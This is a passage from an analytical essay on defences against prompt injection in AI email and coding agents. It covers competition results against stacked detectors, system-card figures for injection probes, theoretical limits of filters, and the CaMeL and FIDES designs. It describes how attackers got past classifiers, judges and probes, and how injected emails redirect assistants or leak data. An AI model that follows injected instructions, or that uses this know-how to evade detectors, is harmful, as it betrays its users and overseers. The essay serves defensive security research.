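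The organisers told participants how each defence worked and pointed them to the published papers. After every submission, participants learned whether the assistant had retrieved their email, whether the defence had detected it, and which parts of the attack had worked. Failed attempts carried no penalty. The organisers did not reveal the assistant's system prompt, the exact spotlighting markers, the name of the email tool, or what the assistant wrote.

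In the combined setting, a single flag covered all the checks, so a team whose email was blocked could not tell which check had caught it. But teams could practise against each check alone in the other settings, and they often reused a strategy from one setting in another.

The table shows what share of the teams that tried each setting eventually succeeded. All results are for the hardest level, with GPT-4o-mini as the target model.

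| Defence | Teams that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% |
| LLM judge | 31.8% |
| All at once | 16.6% |

Combining the four defences roughly halved the attack success rate compared with the best single defence, to 16.6%. If success against each defence were independent of success against the others, the combined rate would be the product of the four individual rates, or 4.4%. One likely reason for the higher rate is that teams that could beat one defence could often beat the rest. The teams that attempted the hardest setting may also have been the most skilled. The table of results gives no team counts, so the 16.6% could reflect a single success among six teams.

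Abdelnabi and colleagues also counted how many submissions each successful team made before its first success. The average was 89 against the text classifier, 159 against TaskTracker and 506 against the LLM judge. Overall, teams made between five and six times as many attempts against the judge as against the classifier, though the ratio ranged from about 4 at the first level to 11 at the third. The standard deviations are larger than the averages, so a few very persistent teams strongly influenced the results. The counts cover each check separately, not the three combined.

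### Evading the checks and redirecting the assistant

Of the 371,000 submissions in the first phase, about 24,400 made the assistant send exactly the message the attacker wanted. The checks flagged 21,400 of these, or 88%, so fewer than 1% of all submissions succeeded completely.

Flagged submissions were also more effective against the target model, which used its email tool in response to 19% of them, compared with 4% of the undetected ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which the changes that hide an attack also weaken it. If they are right, each extra check gives the attacker another condition to satisfy, and satisfying it makes the attack less effective.

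The size of the trade-off is uncertain. Participants sometimes sent harmless texts just to observe a defence, and those would count as undetected emails that had no effect. The undetected group also includes every submission to the spotlighting setting, which had no detection check.

### Which misses overlapped?

After the competition, the researchers reran the checks on the 25,323 emails from the first phase that had made the assistant use its email tool. Two versions of the text classifier caught 60% and 68%, while the LLM judge caught 99.4%. The researchers also calculated how many attacks each combination would catch if a flag from any one check counted as a catch. The table compares the actual misses with the number expected from multiplying the separate miss rates. It uses the first version of the classifier and two versions of TaskTracker, which rely on the language models Phi-3 and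 Phi-4.

| Combination | Misses if independent | Actual misses |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier and TaskTracker (Phi-3) | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| Classifier and TaskTracker (Phi-4) | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| Both versions of TaskTracker | 2.8% | 7.3% |
| Classifier and both versions of TaskTracker | 1.1% | 4.4% |
| Classifier and LLM judge | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| All four | 0.007% | 0.2% |

Every combination of checks missed more attacks than it would have if the checks failed independently. With all four checks, about 50 attacks got through instead of the expected two. The classifier and the Phi-3 version of TaskTracker, which detect attacks in very different ways, overlapped least in the attacks they missed, while the two versions of TaskTracker overlapped much more. An operator choosing a second check would therefore gain more from a different method than from another version of the same one.

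The quality of the checks mattered more than their number. The judge alone missed 0.6% of these attacks, while the three other checks together missed 4.4%. But most of the 25,323 emails came from people who were trying to beat some other defence, so for the judge this was close to a static test. When teams attacked the judge directly at the hardest level, nearly a third succeeded.

Abdelnabi and colleagues measured false alarms on 1,000 real business emails from the Enron collection, which contain many ordinary instructions. The classifier flagged none, the two versions of TaskTracker flagged 4.0% and 5.7%, the judge flagged 5.0%, and the four combined flagged 10.0%. If their errors were independent, the combined rate would have been 14%, so the checks flagged some of the same harmless emails, just as they missed some of the same attacks. They consider 10% too high for a deployed system without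 further calibration.

Suppose an office receives 1,000 harmless emails and one attack every day. Based on the figures above, replacing the judge with all four checks would stop one more attack every 250 days and block 50 more harmless emails every day, or 12,500 harmless emails for each extra attack stopped. This estimate is rough because the recall and false alarm tests may not have used the same thresholds. It also covers only attacks that nobody has adapted to the checks. The combination helped more against the competition's adaptive attackers, halving the share of teams that succeeded.

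### The strengthened second phase

The organisers improved the defences after the first phase and ran a shorter competition in March and April 2025, which received 90,916 submissions. They updated the classifier, TaskTracker and the judge's prompt, and added defensive instructions to the assistant's own prompt. They also removed special tokens from incoming emails and blocked close paraphrases of attacks from the first phase. They kept only the two simplest levels, in which the assistant summarises recent emails.

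Nobody beat the full combination of defences when GPT-4o-mini was the target model. With the smaller Phi-3 model, a leaderboard from this phase lists three successes against the same combination at the first level, compared with 23 against the classifier and six against the judge.

The attacks themselves had become harder to detect. When the researchers tested the checks on 3,688 second-phase emails that had triggered the tool, the first classifier's recall was 42.5%, down from 60.4% on the earlier emails. The judge's recall fell from 99.4% to 96.5%, so it missed nearly six times as large a share. TaskTracker's recall rose, reaching 99.8% in the Phi-4 version. Probably the best argument for combining checks is that a stack can stay strong overall when its parts weaken against different attacks.

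The zero is still weak evidence of lasting security. The second phase lasted five weeks and drew about a quarter as many submissions as the first, and teams could not reuse their old attacks. The organisers changed so many things at once that they can't say which change was responsible. The results also come from an assistant with only one harmful action available.

Newer target models still need the checks. The researchers replayed competition attacks, without adapting them further, on models released or tested later. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 23% on GPT-5.

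### Prompt-shield's detectors together

Munirathinam argues that independent detection signals force an attacker to satisfy several conditions at once, and that this is strictly harder than evading a stronger version of one signal. Adding a check does constrain the attacker further, provided that it rules out some texts the attacker could have used. But several checks are not always harder to evade than one stronger check. In the LLMail-Inject replay, one strong judge missed fewer attacks than three weaker checks combined.

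He tested the idea himself on the 20 short inputs that had evaded prompt-shield's writing-style detector. The full set of detectors caught all 20, and it caught 14 when he switched off the trained classifier. The other detectors therefore covered this particular gap, but they needed the classifier to catch six of the inputs.

But he had adapted the 20 inputs only to the style detector's minimum length. They weren't designed to evade the patterns, the stored attack phrases or the classifier, so the test was static for those detectors. An attacker who wanted to beat the whole stack would change the wording as well as the length. Even for inputs of the same kind, catching 20 out of 20 is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 14% at the 95% confidence level.

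A second test used the business documents with calmly worded injections, none of which the style detector had caught. With the classifier switched off, the combined detectors found 22 of the 30 attacks. The published F1 score of 0.815 implies that they also flagged 2 of the 20 clean documents, as many as the style detector had flagged on its own. If the combination flags whatever any of its detectors flags, the style detector caused both false alarms and caught no attacks. A layer can therefore add false alarms without adding protection on a given kind of text, even if it works completely differently from the other layers.

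Nasr and colleagues are more pessimistic and believe attackers can still get past stacked filters. However, each success rate they report for filters comes from testing a single filter in front of one target model. Since each of the four filters was weak alone, a stack of them would plausibly fail too, but the results don't show how many more queries an attacker would need to get past it.

### Recent models with and without safeguards

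Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 with a safety report, the *System Card* (2026), which compares attacks with and without "prompt injection probes". These probes check the results of the model's tools before the model acts on them and flag anything that resembles an injected instruction.

The attacker was Shade, an automated tool made by Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and human expertise. It had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The table gives the attack success rate per attempt and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The models reasoned at length before acting, except where noted in the table.

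| Model | Attempts, no probes | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, no probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 | 18 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 31 | 20 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 | 11 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.09% | 7 | 5 |
| Sonnet 5, without reasoning | 0.15% | 0.20% | 4 | 7 |

On Fable 5.1, the probes stopped 78% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded but protected only 13 of the 31 vulnerable scenarios. If attempts were independent, a 2.05% chance per attempt would have produced at least one success in about 98% of scenarios. The actual figure was 45%, so the successes must have been concentrated in certain scenarios.

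The target model again mattered more than the extra check. Sonnet 5 without probes was vulnerable in at most seven scenarios, far fewer than Fable 5.1 with them. In the last row, the probes appear to help the attacker. This is probably noise, because a check that only flags text should not make an attack more effective. Noise of this size suggests that differences of about three scenarios mean little.

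Gray Swan had trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios, an advantage that real attackers rarely have. But the training used earlier Claude models, and Gray Swan then ran the tool unchanged on the new ones, so a fresh search aimed at Fable 5.1 and its probes might have done better.

Fable 5.1 without probes looked much safer on a static benchmark of 1,804 attacks that participants had written for earlier competitions. Attacks succeeded in only 0.3% of coding cases after 15 attempts, whereas 31 of 40 scenarios were vulnerable in the adaptive test. The two tests used different scenarios, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of adaptation exactly.

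Anthropic's Claude Code has a second classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. Anthropic says the probes act on data coming in and the classifier on actions going out, so an attack would have to defeat both. The coding figures measure only the effect of the probes, so they don't show how often both layers would miss the same attack.

Earlier results on agents that control a computer screen follow the same pattern. VentureBeat reported that 200 attempts breached Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These percentages match 11 and 8 breaches in 14 scenarios, so the sample may have been very small.

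Tests on web browsing look much better. The Decoder reported that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. For the later Fable 5.1 tests, Anthropic used browser attacks it had generated against an older model, Opus 4.7, and noted that they still worked on newer models without additional safeguards. If the Opus 5 test used the same method, the zero is partly due to the safeguards and is weak evidence of how the system would hold up against an attacker who adapts to them.

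Figures for other developers' models are harder to use here. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a score of 97.13% for resisting indirect injection and 99.99% for direct injection. Neither score separates the model's own resistance from the effect of any checks around it. The evidence on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon comes from PromptArmor, a security company that shares its name with Shi and colleagues' defence. The company says its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on that model. This suggests that Gemini 4 Carbon is unusually resistant but not immune, though PromptArmor sells security services and has an interest in finding such attacks.

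### One larger check

Extra layers raise the attacker's cost but don't remove the weakness, because a stack of checks is itself a check. If check i gives a text x the score sᵢ(x) and has the threshold tᵢ, the stack blocks x when

max over i of ( sᵢ(x) − tᵢ ) ≥ 0

A stack of checks has a single decision boundary, made up of pieces of the separate ones, and an attacker can search for a way past it just as with one check. Usable texts are rarer, however, because each must exploit a mismatch between the target model and every check at once. The boundary is also harder to learn from a single verdict. But the operator has less room to block more, because the false alarms of several checks have already used up much of what users will tolerate.

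The extra effort may stop an opportunist, but not a patient attacker with a private copy of every check. The second check is therefore most useful if it detects attacks differently from the first, the attacker can't download it, and the operator never reveals which check blocked an email.

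## How far does the argument reach?

The evidence so far concerns existing filters, and someone may yet build a much better one. Three theoretical papers help show whether the weakness lies in today's filters or in filtering itself. All three are about judging whether a text is harmful, so the argument may not apply to defences that make no such judgement.

### Judging text by its meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) studies filters that accept or block text based on its meaning. Its first argument rests on Rice's theorem, a result about computer programs. No procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has a given behaviour, unless all programs have that behaviour or none do. A prompt can contain a program, so no filter can judge every prompt correctly.

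The researchers acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, because real prompts have a maximum length and real computers have finite memory. An operator could also avoid the problem by blocking every text that contains a program. The theorem rules out a filter that never makes either kind of error, but it doesn't show how many errors a good filter would make.

The paper's second result concerns a model's output and holds for texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can disguise its answer in any reversible way the user requests, and that the filter can't determine which disguises the reader can undo. Any harmless-looking answer could then be a harmful one in disguise, so a filter that has to block every answer that might decode to something harmful must block everything or nothing.

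Few operators would adopt such a strict rule. Models also make mistakes when they follow complicated instructions, though a model that can run code makes fewer. Most importantly for prompt injection, Glukhov and colleagues did not prove a matching result for filters on a model's input. They also describe a partial solution in which the model can return only answers from a list approved in advance, which prevents unexpected answers but makes the model much less useful.

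### Recognising an attack and withstanding it

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that recognising an altered image is almost as hard as classifying it correctly, if computing time doesn't matter. Researchers had long thought recognising it was easier. His "detector" is a classifier that can also refuse to answer, much like a target model with a filter in front of it. It succeeds on an image if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within a distance ε.

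Suppose a detector fails on a share β of images. Tramèr proved that anyone who has this detector can use it to build a classifier that never refuses, with the following guarantee:

error of detector at distance ε = β ⟹ error of classifier at distance ε/2 ≤ β

The same relationship holds for error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. The new classifier would need an impractically long search for each image, so the theorem is mainly useful for checking whether claims about a detector are plausible.

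Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any that existed. One detector, for example, supposedly achieved 75% accuracy on small colour photographs under attacks of size 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30% at that size. He attributes most of these claims to a lack of adaptive testing.

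The theorem leaves open the possibility of robust detection, since progress on classification would also allow progress on detection. It also requires a measure of distance between the original and altered versions of an input. For text, this might be the number of changed words, but a supplier can rewrite a whole email, so a guarantee about small changes wouldn't cover many useful attacks.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

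A small classifier can't do all the computing that a large target model does. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to prove a theorem about filters that run much faster than the model and have to accept ordinary prompts. If time-lock puzzles exist, some language models have harmful prompts that no such filter can tell apart from ordinary ones. Time-lock puzzles are encrypted messages that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computing.

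This is an extreme case of the mismatch between check and target model in the general argument. The assumption about speed is realistic for small classifiers, but the theorem proves only that such language models can exist, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the one in their proof may behave in a contrived way. They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, but the theorem does not establish this for any particular model in use.

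The main theorem doesn't cover an LLM judge as large as the target model, because the judge isn't much faster than the target. Two other versions of the theorem do cover slower filters, but only if the model cooperates with the attacker.

Ball and colleagues also proved that an output filter can fail even if it has more computing power than the model. This result assumes that nobody can easily tell from an answer whether it will do harm. They note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise.

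### Checking for a known secret

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested a case where harm is easy to recognise. They placed three secrets, including an access token, in a model's system prompt, and an automated attacker tried to extract them by direct injection. The attacker and the target both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters off. The attacker sent ten texts per round for up to 500 rounds and used the target's replies to improve later texts.

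The researchers gave each reply a leak score from 0 to 1, adding 0.3 for each secret it revealed and smaller amounts for other wording from the system prompt. They sent more than 20,000 attacks to nine configurations, one of which had no defence. The table shows when the score first reached 0.9, a nearly complete leak.

| Defence | Round of first near-complete leak |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Rule filter and LLM classifier on the input | 39 |
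| Security instructions in the system prompt | 49 |
| Delimiters around the user's text | 84 |
| Security instructions at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Priority levels for instructions | 247 |
| Output check | none in 500 |
| All of the above | none in 500 |
| All except the output check | none in 500 |

The output check is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. In repeated runs, Deep and colleagues found no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the two configurations that included this check. The number of attacks is unclear, because they describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000.

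They write that every defence that relied on the model eventually broke. This is true of each one alone, but the combination without the output check never leaked a secret and leaked only fragments of the prompt, in 23 of 5,000 attacks. The two-part check on incoming text was the first defence to fail, even though it doesn't rely on the target model to protect itself.

A known secret is unusually easy to check for. The operator has the exact string, and a random token almost never appears in an ordinary reply, so the check can block it every time with hardly any false alarms. The check doesn't need to interpret the reply, so no argument in the text can change the result. By contrast, nobody can list every harmful instruction that might arrive in an office inbox.

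The absence of leaks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scoring program looked for the same exact text as the output check, so a reply that passed the check could hardly have counted as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both would miss a secret that the model had reworded or encoded, the kind of disguise in Glukhov and colleagues' second result. Most of the study's researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tests of such defences.

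They recommend keeping secrets out of the prompt where possible. A model can't reveal a token it never receives, however the attacker words the request.

### CaMeL: the plan comes first

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, applies similar reasoning to a model's actions by limiting what any text can make the assistant do, rather than trying to recognise hostile text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after more than two years of "alarmingly little progress".

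Suppose the office worker asks the assistant to summarise the morning's inbox and send the summary to a manager. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the design, which would handle this request as follows:

1. A planning model receives the worker's request and a description of the tools, but none of the emails. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, has them summarised and sends the summary to the manager.
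2. Ordinary software runs the program. It stores the emails in a variable whose contents the planning model never receives.
3. A second language model, which has no access to tools, processes the emails and writes the summary.
4. The software labels every piece of data with its origin and permitted readers. The summary inherits the labels of the emails.
5. Before each tool call, the software compares these labels with the operator's security policies and can refuse the call.

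If one of the emails tells the second model to forward a contract to a stranger, the model may well try, but it can't send anything. The program has no step for forwarding contracts, and no wording in an email can add one. Even an attacker who has read the full design therefore gains nothing by rewording the order.

The labels are needed when an action depends on untrusted data. If the worker had asked the assistant to send the summary to the address in the latest email, an attacker could have supplied that address. The plan would allow the message, and only a policy about permitted readers could stop it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this reliance on where data came from with fragile string matching.

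A filter is meant to shrink set B, the texts it accepts, until it contains nothing from set A, the texts that redirect the target model. CaMeL lets every text in but leaves A almost empty for attacks that need a new action, so the general argument's first premise, that A is large, does not hold for those attacks.

### FIDES: one decision at a time

FIDES, a design from Microsoft, also relies on labels but doesn't require a complete plan at the start. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that its planning model chooses one action at a time and can use trusted results along the way. When a tool returns untrusted data, the system hides it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name.

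Each label records whether a piece of data is trusted and who may read it. A combination of two texts is untrusted if either part is, and only people who may read both parts may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one email and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. One basic policy allows important actions only if untrusted data did not influence the choice of action. Another allows data to be sent only to people who may read it.

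The planner can read a variable's contents, but its later decisions then count as untrusted, and the policies may block them. A compromise is to have an isolated model answer a narrow question about the contents, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. A yes-or-no answer can hardly carry a new instruction, so a policy can let the planner use it to decide whether to create a calendar entry. An attacker could still cause a false "yes" and put an unwanted meeting in the calendar.

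Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and a fixed attack. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without its policies, and none with the policies on. The benchmark's scoring recorded three in the last case, but the researchers rejected them after a manual review. In that review, they did not count actions that their policies allowed or attacks that only changed the wording of an answer. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policies, though some attacks may still have done harm.

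Testing a filter against one fixed attack would give only weak evidence of how it handles adaptive attackers. Here the protection comes from rules that don't depend on the attack's wording, so the test mainly shows that the software applied them correctly.

### Missing from the adaptive tests

Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their automated search. They explain that the attack was certain to fail in most of their scenarios, because these systems plan without using the attacker's text. They also warn that such designs work only for a limited range of tasks, and suggest testing them on tasks where the right actions depend partly on outside data.

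None of the eight defences that Zhan and colleagues tested had a design of this kind either. The two studies behind Munirathinam's general claim therefore did not test the defences most likely to be exceptions to it. Their high attack success rates are strong evidence about the kinds of defence they attacked, but not about CaMeL or FIDES.

A decision made in advance protects a system only if it rules out what the attacker wants. Nasr and colleagues also didn't test Tool Filter, in which a model removes unnecessary tools before it reads any outside data. In Costa and colleagues' tests, 20 injections succeeded against it, probably because the user's task and the attacker's needed the same tools.

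### The cost in lost tasks

These designs block many legitimate tasks. The table gives the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that Costa and colleagues' GPT-4o agents completed when not under attack.

| Type of task | No defence | Policies alone | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
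| **Average** | **84.3%** | **41.9%** | **50.0%** |

The researchers emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same policies. But it completed 34 points fewer than an agent with no protection. Some of the losses were deliberate. Many banking tasks, for instance, require the agent to open a file and follow its instructions, which the policies forbid. Others happened because GPT-4o confused variables or made unnecessary tool calls. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, used the system better and completed 68% of the travel tasks.

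CaMeL has also had large drawbacks in tests by other researchers. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped every attack with GPT-4o-mini but completed only 30% of harmless tasks. It also used more than twice as many tokens as two other defences that limit an agent's actions. *DefenseComposer* (2026) also found that CaMeL completed 30% of tasks, using nearly five times the usual number of tokens. On a harder benchmark, *ActGuard* (2026) found that CaMeL blocked every attack but completed none of the users' tasks while under attack.

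*AutoDojo* (2026) rates CaMeL the most effective defence it tested, but CaMeL also caused the largest loss of ordinary tasks on four of five models. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this loss tended to shrink as models improved when they tested their extended version of CaMeL, and that it was modest for the strongest models. The 30% figure for GPT-4o-mini is therefore probably too pessimistic for a current model.

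Better models can't fully remove the drawbacks of these defences, because some requests legitimately let outside text influence what the system does next. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 34 of the 41 defences it reviewed could not support such tasks. A system can ask the user to approve each action, but *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that attackers can try to deceive the user too, and that people tire of frequent requests.

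Some developers accept a loss of capability in exchange for security. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper recommending designs that deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks.

### Harm within an allowed plan

The supplier's original attack would still work against CaMeL. The worker wants a summary, so the plan includes writing one, and the second model may follow the supplier's request for first place. If it does, the system will deliver a distorted summary without breaking any rule. CaMeL's developers explicitly left such harms out of their goals, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Costa and colleagues describe a similar weakness in FIDES, where an email could make the summary empty.

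False data can also change which allowed action the system takes. If a worker asks the assistant to pay an invoice only when it is due, a false date could trigger the payment. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls this "branch steering", demonstrates it on agents that operate a computer through its screen, and argues that any defence against it in that setting must be probabilistic. If so, the operator would again depend on a check that an attacker can try to fool.

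Information can also leak indirectly. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system, one of which used errors that an attacker could trigger. FIDES controls the direct movement of data, but an observer might still infer private information from the order in which the agent calls its tools.

Another gap appears when several protected agents work together. In a test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, one agent put a summary of untrusted data into its request to another. The second agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it included the injected instruction in its plan and sent private data to an outsider. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% when the agents sent instructions and data through separate channels.

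All these protections depend on correct policies and software. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that CaMeL assumes an honest user request and correctly written policies. In *CapLite* (2026), 20 of 13,935 attacks on CaMeL with small models succeeded, so even very strong protection can still fail in practice. *INFUSE* (2026) found no measurable protection from a "CaMeL-style" control, though it limits this conclusion to its own adaptation of CaMeL.

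### Estimating hostility and limiting actions

A filter estimates whether a text is hostile from features that its author can change. CaMeL's protection depends instead on where data came from, which a supplier can't change by rewording an email.

By this measure, CaMeL could count as a single-mechanism defence, since its security rests largely on one kind of information. If so, Munirathinam's claim about "any" such defence is too broad. He allows for this in the same paper, writing that defences that survive adaptive attacks tend to use properties an attacker can't easily change, such as a text's origin.

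Knowing a rule that no permitted input can break helps an attacker only if the rule still allows a harmful action, for example by letting certain messages be sent without approval. The operator can close that gap by changing the rule, whereas a filter's operator would have to anticipate new wordings of the same request.

Combining the two approaches can also bring the old weakness back. Costa and colleagues suggest that an operator might mark a document as trusted after a prompt injection classifier has accepted it, but they warn that this could dilute the guarantees. If an attacker got past the classifier, the system would treat their text as trusted and the policies would no longer block it. The claim about known decision boundaries applies to that classifier, as to any check that estimates hostility from the text alone.
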